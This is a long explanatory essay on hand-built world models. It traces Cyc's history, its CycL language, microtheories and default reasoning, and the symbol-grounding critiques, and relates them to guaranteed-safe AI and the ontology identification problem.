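# What Cyc and formal upper ontologies teach about hand-built world models

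## What a hand-built world model is and why AI safety researchers want one

A world model is a formal description of how some part of the world behaves, from which a person or a program can compute consequences. Examples include an engineer's equations for an aircraft in flight and the simulator an epidemiologist uses to follow an outbreak. Most current AI systems learn whatever model of the world they have from data during training, and store it as numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. A hand-built world model is one that people write, statement by statement, in a language with exact rules.

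Since 1984, several groups have tried to describe large parts of the world in this way. Cyc, the best known of these projects, is an attempt to write down common sense. SUMO and Basic Formal Ontology came later and concentrate on the most general categories of things. AI safety researchers have reason to revisit this work because some of them now propose to prove that an AI system is safe relative to an explicit model of the world, an approach called guaranteed-safe AI. Such a proof needs a model that people can trust, and the older projects are a record of attempts to write one.

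### Five statements and a sixth

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat, in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk he gave at Yale in the mid-1980s, took an example from a desk encyclopedia. A sentence about Napoleon's death on St. Helena was followed by one about how greatly the news saddened Wellington. Any reader can tell that Wellington lived longer, though this is in neither sentence. A computer needs the missing steps, and here is one way to supply them.

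| | In English | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Napoleon died at time t₁. | died(Napoleon, t₁) |
| 2 | Wellington was sad at a later time t₂. | sad(Wellington, t₂) ∧ t₁ < t₂ |
| 3 | Whoever is sad at some time is conscious at that time. | sad(x, t) → conscious(x, t) |
| 4 | Whoever is conscious at some time is alive at that time. | conscious(x, t) → alive(x, t) |
| 5 | If one person dies and another is alive later on, the second outlived the first. | died(x, s) ∧ alive(y, t) ∧ s < t → outlived(y, x) |

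The arrow means "if … then", the sign ∧ means "and", x and y stand for any person, and s and t stand for any time. A program can now use the rules to derive new statements from old ones, which is called inference. Statement 2 fits the "if" half of statement 3, with Wellington in place of x, so the program adds conscious(Wellington, t₂). That line fits the "if" half of statement 4, so the program adds alive(Wellington, t₂). Together with statements 1 and 2, this satisfies the "if" half of statement 5, and the program derives a sixth statement that nobody typed in, outlived(Wellington, Napoleon).

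The five typed statements are axioms, which the program takes as true without proof. A knowledge base is a store of axioms about a subject that a program reasons over. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things there are, how they are related, and the rules that hold of them. In the example, the ontology consists of persons and times, relations such as "died" and "alive", and statements 3 to 5. Statements 1 and 2 are facts about two particular men, and replacing them with facts about other people would not change the ontology. An upper ontology covers only the most general categories, such as object, process and quality. Napoleon would go under object and his death under process. Upper ontologies are meant to be shared. If a medical ontology and a military one use the same upper categories, they should be easier to combine.

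Even this toy example depends on the unstated assumption that a human life is a single unbroken stretch of time. If people could die and come back, Wellington might have died before Napoleon and returned in time to hear the news, and statement 5 would still yield the conclusion that he outlived Napoleon. Lenat did include this assumption when he listed what a reader needs to answer the question, and he remarked that such facts are "normally impolite to even mention".

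The derivation also doesn't depend on what the words mean. If we replaced "sad" with "p17" and "alive" with "p18" throughout, every step would still be valid.

### Expert systems and the car with measles

People began writing knowledge into programs on a serious scale with expert systems, which stored specialists' rules of thumb in a single narrow field. DENDRAL, an early one from Stanford that dates from around 1965, took a chemical formula and listed the molecular structures that could have it. According to Lenat, topology alone allows about 43 million structures in a typical case, and chemists' rules about which ones were plausible let the program consider far fewer. MYCIN, which E. H. Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the mid-1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs for them. Lenat describes its task more narrowly, as deciding which of five kinds of meningitis a patient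 was most likely to have, and says it did this better than most experts. Its medical knowledge was soon dated, according to a National Academies chapter on expert systems for the space station.

The builders wrote these programs as lists of IF–THEN rules, largely because experts cannot say everything they know in one sitting. A builder would get a rough version running, try it on cases, ask the expert what had gone wrong and add a rule. UT Austin's course notes *Interaction with Expert* give the example of a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever, headache and heart symptoms. The program proposed both lung cancer, with a certainty of 0.81, and endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, which was what she had. The physician agreed that lung cancer was consistent with the symptoms but would never have expected it in someone so young, so the builders added rules to exclude certain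 cancers in young patients.

Lenat gave a medical example that goes further. A diagnosis program might contain the rule that if a doctor asks a patient about a condition and the patient says yes, the patient has it. This works until a patient lies, perhaps about a family history of insanity. Whoever maintains the program then adds "unless this is something the patient might lie about", and has to add another clause after each new mistake. The expert left the condition about lying out of the original rule because it is ordinary knowledge about people, not knowledge about diagnosis.

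The programs could fail absurdly outside their own fields. In the version of the story in *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), someone gives a program for diagnosing skin disease a 1969 Chevrolet as its patient. The car has rust spots, so the user answers yes when the program asks whether there are spots on the body. The user also reports that the spots are reddish-brown and that there are no more of them on the trunk than elsewhere. The program diagnoses measles.

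This story comes from Lenat. Panton and colleagues, a group at his company that included Lenat himself, credit it to earlier work by him and his collaborator R. V. Guha. According to an obituary in Stanford Magazine, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), the car was his own and he loved telling the story. Neither account names the program. In the Yale talk he made the same point by saying that MYCIN, if asked to help with a broken bicycle, will diagnose which kind of meningitis the bicycle has. The Chevrolet story is therefore probably an illustration rather than a documented incident. The failure it describes is easy to believe, since a program that contains only rules about skin has no rule for rejecting a car. Panton and colleagues also give a more mundane example, a loan program that approves an 18-year-old applicant who reports twenty years in the same job.

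John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called such programs "brittle" in a passage quoted in *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985). He meant that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind, and that they usually "do not recognize their own limitations". Lenat and colleagues named a second obstacle, the amount of labor needed to get knowledge out of experts and into a machine. They thought that giving a program enough general knowledge would help with both problems. When people run out of specialist knowledge, they fall back on more general knowledge, and the program could do the same. It would also be easier to teach, because a builder could explain new things in terms of knowledge already in the program.

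A handful of axioms would be enough to rule out measles in the Chevrolet. A Chevrolet is a car, cars are inanimate, inanimate objects do not get diseases, and measles is a disease, so the Chevrolet does not have measles. Panton and colleagues print a similar derivation from Cyc, showing that the Earth cannot run a marathon because no inanimate object can. Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to build a store of such axioms large enough to serve any program.

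Axioms like these are harder to get right than they look, because most have exceptions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the rule that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This rule fails during heart surgery and in total darkness.

### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

AI safety researchers come to world models with a different problem. Developers mostly check an AI system by testing it, often with people who try to provoke bad behavior. Such tests can find failures, but they cannot show that none remain. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They would like the developers of dangerous systems to supply a quantitative argument that the system is safe, closer to what an aircraft manufacturer supplies.

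Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as having three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world outside it. The safety specification formally states, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If it cannot find such a proof, it produces a weaker quantitative assurance, such as a bound on the probability of failure. They add that the specification should encode how much risk a society is willing to bear, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

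Where feasible, AI safety researchers want the model to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behavior the real system can show, and possibly more. For example, a self-driving car's model might allow a pedestrian at the curb to step out at any moment, at any speed up to a sprint. The model does not predict what the pedestrian will do, but if the car avoids a collision in all of those cases, it avoids one in the case that actually happens.

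The verifier needs the world model because harm depends on the effects of a system's outputs. Without one, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. Suppose an AI system designs drugs and the specification limits their toxicity. The system outputs a chemical formula, but whether the molecule poisons anyone depends on human bodies, so any proof about its toxicity requires a model of human bodies.

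The guarantee is therefore only as good as the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this for a simple case. If a verifier proves a system safe for n steps relative to a world model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then the system stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this bound is about 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand.

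### Ontology identification

The framework leaves open whether people write the world model or a machine learns it. A learned model raises the problem of ontology identification: finding the parts of an AI system's internal representation that correspond to the concepts people care about. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, gives the example of a machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, since diamond is carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms.

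Now suppose the machine predicts its camera signal with whatever programs predict it best. One of those programs might represent the surroundings accurately down to the atom, but the designers would still not know where in the program carbon is represented. Arbital calls this problem "unknown representation". It would not arise if the designers had chosen the format themselves, for example by representing each carbon atom as a token numbered 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. They could then measure diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

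A related difficulty, "unknown substrate", is that the designers may be wrong about what the world is made of. Designers in 1900 might have built a world model in which atoms have no inner parts. Their definition of carbon would have matched nothing in the real world, where atoms have nuclei, and the machine would have looked for diamond somewhere else.

AI safety researchers want a hand-built world model because nobody would have to decode the AI system's own concepts. The people who write the model choose its terms and can write the safety specification in the same terms. The verifier then checks what the system does against the model, regardless of how the system represents carbon or harm.

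Hand-built models have repeatedly faced four difficulties that bear on that hope. Brittleness is sudden, gross failure on cases slightly outside those the builders had in mind. Incompleteness is the lack of axioms that a correct conclusion depends on, often because they seemed too obvious to write down. Upkeep is the continual work of correcting a model as the world changes and people learn more about it. Grounding is the problem of connecting a symbol in the model to the thing in the world that its builder meant it to represent.

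## 1984 to 1994: Cyc's plan to write down common sense

Before Cyc, Lenat tried to build programs that would make discoveries by themselves. His doctoral project, a 1976 program named AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to try next. One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly looser version may be more interesting. AM kept a list of scored tasks, always did the one with the highest score, and added new concepts and tasks as it went. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat regularly looked through the output and named the concepts he recognized, such as the primes.

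AM eventually stopped making discoveries. Michael Hiltzik (2001) reports in the *Los Angeles Times* that it fell back on elementary arithmetic and finally halted with a warning that no task on its list scored above 200. Lenat blamed its fixed set of heuristics. He estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so the program could make only about as many discoveries as it had heuristics.

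His next program, EURISKO, could also invent heuristics. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a tournament of the space-war game Traveller, although Lenat credited himself with 60 percent of the win and the program with 40 percent. EURISKO eventually stopped making discoveries too, because it had a limited number of heuristics for inventing heuristics.

Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can borrow from everything else they know. Lenat and colleagues illustrated this with an analogy between medicine and warfare, in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If a program has a military rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, the analogy suggests one. A program can only do this if it already contains a good deal of knowledge about both subjects.

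Reading has the same difficulty. Lenat argued in his 1995 article that a program needs common sense before it can learn from text. His example was "The box is in the pen", where the pen must be an enclosure because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Text would be the quickest source of common sense, but a program without any could not learn from it, so the only solution he saw was to type in the first large stock of knowledge by hand.

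### Four hundred articles, then thirty thousand

Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium that US companies set up in response to Japan's "fifth-generation" computer project. *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (Copeland 1997) puts the initial budget at $50 million.

The 1985 plan was to encode the articles in a one-volume desk encyclopedia. A small group of AI researchers would start with about 400 articles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 99 percent, about 30,000 articles, mostly by copying and editing existing entries. To enter Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed between the two alloys.

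The first article the researchers tried was about coke, the fuel. They began by storing what its three sentences state as a frame, which is a record with named slots:

| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of | solid fuel |
| Color | gray |
| Main ingredient | carbon |
| Hardness | high |
| Porosity | high |
| Used in | smelting |
| Left over from | coking |

Next they moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it holds. A description of how irrigation works, for example, ended up almost entirely under "transporting", where the frames for rain and evaporation could use it too. Then they wrote down what the article's author had taken for granted, such as that half a lump of coke is still coke, that a fuel stores energy for release at another time or place, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless the products are worth more than what goes in. They were surprised by how often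 economics and human motives came up. They also looked for unstated steps between one sentence and the next, such as the fact that Wellington outlived Napoleon. Finally, they wrote test questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer. Whenever Cyc got one wrong, they added the missing fact or method.

Lenat and colleagues expected this general knowledge to reduce brittleness by helping Cyc find exceptions to its rules. For the diagnostic rule that went wrong when patients lied to the doctor, a builder would record in Cyc that asking a patient is a kind of querying. Cyc would already contain the facts that querying involves communicating and remembering, that communication requires the listener to understand and the speaker to want to communicate, and that memories have to be accurate. By negating each requirement, it could list exceptions to the rule: the patient misunderstood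 the question, misremembered the answer or didn't want to tell the truth, or the doctor misunderstood the reply. The list would not include a deaf patient until someone added more knowledge about hearing. Lenat and colleagues conceded that one can always describe an action in more detail, so the list of exceptions could always grow.

They estimated that the larger team's work would take about 150 person-years. They assumed that each person would finish one paragraph a day, and most of the 30,000 articles are one paragraph long, so the estimate implies about 200 working days a year. It also assumes that later articles would need far fewer new common-sense frames. In the fall of 1985, an average article still required dozens, and they guessed that this would fall to about one for every ten articles. That would make 3,000 new frames in total, compared with 900,000 at 30 frames per article.

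Later estimates were closer to the second number. In 1991, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who had pioneered expert systems at Stanford, wrote that Cyc would need about a million concepts, and they listed several ways to reach that figure. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 articles by 30 concepts each. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, multiplied four new concepts an hour by 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21, although 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep. Another estimate assumed a trillion brain cells, one for each possible link between two concepts, which gives a million concepts because a million times a million is a trillion. These guesses happen to agree, but the same methods could easily give other answers. Decades later, Lenat recalled that before the project began, he and several colleagues had estimated it would take 1,000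 to 3,000 person-years, far more than the 150 in the published plan.

By around 1990 the team had also changed what it typed in, from the printed words of an encyclopedia to the knowledge a reader needs to understand them. Lenat described this as a move from the black to the white. He still expected Cyc to learn by reading once it had enough of this knowledge, with people there only to help, and he thought this would start around 1995. The journalist Paul Wallich reported in 1991 that Cyc would break even at about ten million facts, in 1994 or 1995.

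### From frames to CycL

Frames caused trouble early on. If the "hardness" slot for coke has the value "high," the frame doesn't specify what coke is being compared with. Coke is hard for a solid fuel, but not next to steel. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings of "Grebes have small wings," including that the wings are short next to a meterstick, short for a water bird, or small relative to the rest of the grebe. They gave each meaning its own kind of slot.

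A more serious limit is that a slot relates exactly two things, the subject of the frame and the value. Lenat's 1995 article lists statements that do not fit this pattern. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things. "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" consists of three nested statements. "Every married person married someone" is about all married people and does not say whom any of them married.

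The team therefore replaced frames with a logical language, CycL. Its core is first-order logic, in which a relation can take any number of arguments and a statement can begin with "for every x" (written ∀x) or "there is a y" (written ∃y). The first and third examples then become easy to write:

- between(Austin, Dallas, SanAntonio)
- ∀x (married(x) → ∃y marriedTo(x, y))

CycL adds ways to make statements about other statements, which are needed to represent beliefs and wishes. It also lets people build names out of parts, so LiquidForm(nitrogen) refers to liquid nitrogen without a separate entry for it. According to Lenat's later account, this rewrite took place around 1990 and involved re-entering much of the existing knowledge.

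### Statements that are true by default

Most common-sense rules have exceptions, but a rule in ordinary logic must hold in every case. If all birds fly, penguins are birds and penguins do not fly, then a penguin named Pingu both flies and doesn't fly. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

Cyc's builders first attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was. The numbers were mostly invented. Nobody knows the exact probability that you can see another person's nose but not their heart, only that it is high. People also began to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would override another. Any two numbers can be compared, so each adjustment could affect other people's rules on unrelated subjects. Lenat judged this unmanageable with dozens of people and hundreds of thousands of rules.

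CycL has five truth values: always true, true by default, unknown, false by default and always false. "Birds fly" is true by default. To decide whether Pingu the penguin flies, the program collects arguments for and against and compares them, sometimes using an explicit statement that one assertion is less likely than another. It concludes that Pingu does not fly, because "penguins do not fly" overrides "birds fly".

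This fits the way people talk, but it means that new information can overturn a conclusion. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some axioms still follows when someone adds more. Cyc, by contrast, concludes by default that a bird named Pingu flies, and has to withdraw that conclusion when someone tells it that Pingu is a penguin.

### Events as objects

Sentences about events raised a different problem. The obvious way to write "John gave Mary a book" is

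gave(John, Mary, Book1)

The relation has only three places, so anyone who wants to add that the giving happened in August must define a new relation with four. Adding that it happened in a library requires another with five. Each version needs its own rules about what giving involves.

Cyc's builders followed the philosopher Donald Davidson and treated the event as a thing in its own right, with a name such as e:

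- isa(e, Giving)
- giver(e, John)
- recipient(e, Mary)
- gift(e, Book1)

To add the month, they write month(e, August) and leave the rest unchanged. The longer description only adds a statement, so anything that follows from the shorter one still follows. The drawback is that a four-word predicate turns into several assertions, and anyone writing a rule about giving has to know which role names earlier writers chose.

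### Microtheories

At first, every assertion went into one common pool, so whoever wrote it had to make it true in all circumstances. This proved impractical even for the rule about seeing noses, which holds only in light, for sighted people, and at a reasonably short distance.

The team then divided the knowledge base into microtheories, bundles of assertions that share assumptions. One of them might assume daylight and healthy adults, and another might describe a novel in which vampires exist. CycL writes ist(m, p) for "statement p is true in microtheory m". So the knowledge base can contain both of these:

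- ist(EverydayLife, ¬∃x vampire(x))
- ist(DraculaNovel, vampire(Dracula))

They do not contradict each other, because each applies only in its own microtheory. To use an assertion in a different microtheory, the program must add as conditions any assumptions that the two microtheories do not share. If "people can see each other's noses" moves from the daylight microtheory to one about a dark cellar, it becomes "if there is light, people can see each other's noses". The cellar has no light, so the program cannot use this rule to conclude that people there can see each other's noses.

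With this change, Lenat gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent. He and Feigenbaum argued in 1991 that a very large knowledge base does not need global consistency and probably cannot have it. Lenat compared the result to a suit of armor, in which small rigid plates meet at individually shaped joints. The same approach let the team avoid some very old disputes. For example, the team wrote several theories of time that each cover common cases, instead of looking for the one correct theory.

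Lenat's argument is persuasive for a store of common sense, since people also reason well about novels without believing them. Still, somebody has to decide which microtheory each assertion belongs in, and the program has to pick the right microtheories when it answers a question. In 1995 Cyc had hundreds of long-lived microtheories. By 2010 it had more than 20,000, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and the computer scientists Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran found that choosing the right one could take a trained ontologist several minutes. If the program chooses the wrong one, it can reason validly and still get a wrong answer, as it would if it reasoned about a cellar in the daylight microtheory.

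### Why Cyc misses some conclusions

An inference method is complete if it can derive everything that follows from the axioms. Cyc's builders wanted an expressive language and fast answers, and they could not have completeness as well.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can determine, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. First-order logic can describe each step of any program, so one can write axioms from which the statement "program P eventually stops" follows exactly when P does stop. If an inference method always finished and always reported correctly whether a statement follows, it could be used to determine whether any program stops, so no such method can exist. Complete methods for first-order logic do exist, but they may search forever when a statement does not follow. For full second-order logic, which can also generalize over properties,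 no method can find all the consequences.

A designer can make complete inference fast by restricting the language, roughly as a database does, but the restricted language can't express statements such as what Israel believes the United States wanted. If the designer keeps both the rich language and a complete method, inference is slow. Lenat wrote that the team "gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency".

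To make reasoning fast, the team separated the language people write in from the forms the program reasons with. People write in CycL, at what Lenat called the epistemological level, and the program translates it into other forms at the heuristic level, each suited to a specialized reasoner. For example, a reasoner for categories can find out whether surgeons are people by following stored links from surgeon to doctor to person, without general theorem proving. Another reasoner can use a single default assertion that people in one profession rarely belong to another, unless one profession is a kind of the other. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations in 1995, so this assertion replaced roughly a million others, such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

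Lenat counted two such forms in Cyc in 1986, 20 in 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022, each with its own reasoner. Cyc came to use the most general reasoner only as a last resort. It was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and the team turned it off in 2010. So when Cyc fails to derive a statement, the statement may be false, an axiom may be missing, or the axioms may be there but no reasoner reached the answer in time.

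### The statue that melted

None of this machinery helps when an axiom is slightly wrong. The journalist Clive Thompson, in the 2001 magazine article *The Know-It-All Machine*, tells how Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue is still a statue after someone melts it into slag. Its builders had told it that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, and it had applied this to the statue. Thompson does not print the axioms, but this set produces the mistake:

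| | In English | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S is a bronze statue at time t₁. | is(S, BronzeStatue, t₁) |
| 2 | S melts between t₁ and t₂. | melts(S, t₁, t₂) |
| 3 | Bronze statues are a kind of bronze thing. | kindOf(BronzeStatue, BronzeThing) |
| 4 | Bronze statues are a kind of statue. | kindOf(BronzeStatue, Statue) |
| 5 | Being a bronze thing survives melting. | survives(BronzeThing) |
| 6 | If membership of a kind survives melting, so does membership of its subkinds. | survives(k) ∧ kindOf(j, k) → survives(j) |
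| 7 | A thing that melts still belongs to any of its kinds that survive melting. | is(x, k, t) ∧ survives(k) ∧ melts(x, t, u) → is(x, k, u) |
| 8 | Whatever belongs to a subkind belongs to the wider kind. | is(x, j, t) ∧ kindOf(j, k) → is(x, k, t) |

Statements 3, 5 and 6 imply survives(BronzeStatue). With statements 1, 2 and 7, the program derives is(S, BronzeStatue, t₂), which means the puddle is a bronze statue at t₂. Statements 4 and 8 then imply is(S, Statue, t₂).

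Statement 6 is to blame, though it looks harmless and is often useful. It lets a builder say once that bronze survives melting and have this apply to every variety of bronze. One repair is to keep it as a default and add a stronger statement about statues:

9. is(x, Statue, t) ∧ melts(x, t, u) → ¬is(x, Statue, u)

Now S is not a statue at t₂. Statements 4 and 8 then imply that it cannot be a bronze statue either, which overrides the default. The program can still derive that S is bronze, as it should.

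Next, suppose a scrapyard crushes the statue into a flat slab. Statement 9 does not apply, because nothing has melted. Cyc also needs some rule that things stay what they are unless something changes them, or it could not infer that a statue in the park will be there tomorrow. By that rule, the slab is still a statue. The builders could replace "melts" with "loses its shape" in statement 9, which would cover both melting and crushing. But the new version would imply that the Venus de Milo is not a statue, because it has lost both arms.

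Cyc's builders had left out the fact that statues must stay, in Thompson's words, "more or less in their original form". "More or less" is hard to specify because, although a builder can set a threshold for how much shape a statue may lose, the right threshold differs between a damaged portrait and an abstract sculpture, and a museum and a scrap dealer may disagree about it. Each repair fixes the case that prompted it but leaves others to be found later.

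Aristotle used a bronze statue to discuss the same question of how a thing relates to what it is made of. Copeland reviewed how Lenat and his co-author R. V. Guha dealt with substance, causality, reasoning from inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem (how to state what an action leaves unchanged). He found their solutions disappointing. Lenat would probably have replied that he wanted rules that work in common cases, and that philosophers had been waiting too long for perfect ones.

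### The top of the ontology

A category as ordinary as "statue" can cause this much trouble, and Lenat came to think that such categories matter more than the most general ones. He later wrote that his team had wasted a good deal of time getting the very top of Cyc's ontology right.

Lenat changed his mind partly because of a Japanese project, Electronic Dictionary Research, whose ontology he saw in Tokyo in 1986. The ontology first divided things into those with souls and those without, and it put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. Its builders knew that all trees have roots and need water, but they had to write each of these facts twice. Lenat concluded that a poor choice of upper categories makes a knowledge base longer but does no other harm.

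This is right if people remember to write both copies and make any correction to both. Otherwise the program will contain the fact that small trees need water but nothing about large ones, without producing an error message. Lenat also had one team working in one place. Separate groups that want to combine their models have a stronger reason to care about the upper categories, because they cannot easily ask each other what a category was meant to include.

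### Eighty minutes per rule

Lenat later estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes to write, including the time spent finding out what it should say, testing it and debugging it.

His 1995 article implies a much faster rate. It reports about a million hand-written axioms after 100 person-years of work, which is 12 minutes per axiom at 2,000 hours a year. At 80 minutes each, a million axioms would take about 670 person-years. The rate is probably faster because most axioms are simple, such as "surgeons are doctors", and take far less time than a rule about what happens to statues. If so, the average is a poor guide to how long the difficult axioms take.

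The forecast that Wallich reported was out of reach. Even at 12 minutes per fact, ten million facts would have taken 1,000 person-years, ten times the labor of Cyc's whole first decade. The 1995 article instead describes the original aim as a million axioms, which Cyc had by then. Cyc was still not learning by reading, but Lenat wrote that the project was moving toward that point and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

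### Vaughan Pratt's visit

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few outsiders who got to question Cyc in this period. He visited in 1994, shortly before the project left MCC and became a company, Cycorp, in January 1995 (David Whitten, *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, 1996).

Pratt brought a list of questions he expected to ask the system. According to *CYC: Building HAL*, an essay on a University of New Mexico website, he never got to ask most of them. The essay describes the program as impressive for an experiment but somewhat unstable, and hardly ready to work outside a narrow range of tasks.

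*Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a 2001 mailing-list message, summarizes part of Pratt's report. Cyc had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue. The writer's impression was that a correct answer depended mostly on whether someone had typed in that particular fact, and that only a few of the facts led to interesting conclusions when combined with others.

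According to the same message, the knowledge base had tripled since the visit, to 1.4 million assertions, which would put it at a little under half a million in 1994. Shortly before Pratt came, the team had cut it to a quarter of its size by removing redundant assertions. The 1994 estimate is less than half the million given in Lenat's article a year later, though his figure was round and he called the exact count a red herring.

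Stanford Magazine later reported that Pratt thought neither Cyc's reasoning nor its knowledge was as good as advertised. A short session and a few remembered answers are weak evidence about such a large system. Of the two facts Cyc lacked, the diameter of Jupiter is one anyone can look up, and Lenat's team had decided some years earlier to leave such facts to encyclopedias, but Cyc was supposed to contain facts like the color of the sky.

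## 1987 to 1992: the dispute over whether typed-in symbols mean anything

Lenat's team could have met one of Pratt's complaints by typing in that the sky is blue. Between 1987 and 1992, several critics argued that typing in facts would never be enough, because a symbol such as "blue" means something only to the people who type it. Others objected that much of common sense does not consist of statements.

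### McDermott and the limits of deduction

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, attacked logicism, a position he had once held, in his paper "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). Doyle's *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987) describes logicism as the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Reichgelt (1987) lists John McCarthy among its other proponents.

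In a deduction, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. If people mostly reason this way, builders can write down what people know and write the program later, because the axioms already determine what follows. But a doctor who sees a rash and a fever and suspects measles is looking for the best explanation rather than making a deduction. The axiom "whoever has measles gets a rash" leads from the disease to the rash, and the reverse axiom is false. A list of true statements about diseases does not provide a method for finding the best explanation.

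Doyle largely agreed with McDermott. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, judged McDermott too reasonable to have become like the disillusioned Communist who hates Communism more than any born conservative does. The objection applied less to Cyc than to a strictly deductive program, because Cyc weighed arguments for and against a conclusion. The objection also assumes that the axioms are about measles and rashes, which the next critic disputed.

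### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the example of someone who knows no Chinese and has to learn it from a dictionary entirely in Chinese. Each character they look up leads only to more characters, a search Harnad compared to a merry-go-round. They could become very fast at this without ever learning which character means "horse". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the same objection to first-order logic, the core of Cyc's language.

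Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's argument is meant to apply to every kind of AI program, while Harnad's applies only to programs that work with symbols. Harnad also thought the problem had a solution. He wanted symbols whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone outside the system interpreting them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that the words in a book don't meet this requirement because they have meaning only for the book's readers.

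Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, the system first stores copies of what its senses receive, then reduces them to the features that distinguish one category from another, and attaches names to the results. Other symbols can then be built from these. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", and will probably recognize the first one they see. Harnad therefore accepted typed-in definitions as long as they eventually led back to symbols connected to the senses, but Cyc had no such symbols.

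Researchers still disagree about whether anyone has solved the symbol grounding problem. The AI researcher Luc Steels announced in a paper that it had been solved, while *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls it ill-posed.

One of Cyc's own symbols shows how a name can mislead. According to Copeland, Cyc's builders recorded that water in the fuel makes an engine misfire by attaching a label to an if–then statement:

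causal(there is water in the fuel → the engine misfires)

In standard logic, an if–then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Suppose Freddie squashes a french fry with his fork. The statement "if Dan's foot comes down on the fry, the fry is squashed" is then true whatever Dan's foot is doing, because its second half is true. It is also hard to see why this statement should not be labeled "causal", since a descending foot is the kind of thing that squashes fries, even though Dan's foot did not squash this one. People who read the label think of causes, but the program has only an if–then statement with a tag on it.

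### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, wanted to do without most symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that the symbols in a conventional AI program make sense only to an observer who knows from experience what they stand for.

He also doubted that one description of the world could serve every purpose. In a standard AI puzzle, a program has to work out how a monkey can reach some bananas, given a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is enough to solve the puzzle, but not to decide whether the bananas are rotten.

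Brooks proposed that robots sense their surroundings instead of reasoning from a stored description. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. His first robot, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away, with closer obstacles pushing harder, and moved in the direction of the combined push. A second layer of control made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Tom and Jerry, a pair of toy cars, could follow moving objects with a program that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates.

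These robots show that some useful behavior needs very little description, but not how a robot would work out that Wellington outlived Napoleon. Brooks appealed to evolution to bridge that gap. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, whereas expert knowledge goes back only a few hundred years, so he concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and act. He considered whether progress sped up because symbols are so powerful, but rejected that explanation, arguing that robots built around symbols performed worse than his.

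That may be a good reason to build robots his way, but sensing can't show what has not happened yet. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold a 40-ton truck needs a model, because without one the only way to find out is to drive the truck across.

### Shoelaces and birthday kites

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticized AI since 1965. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he argued that common sense is mostly know-how, skill at dealing with things and people, and that this skill is not a collection of facts.

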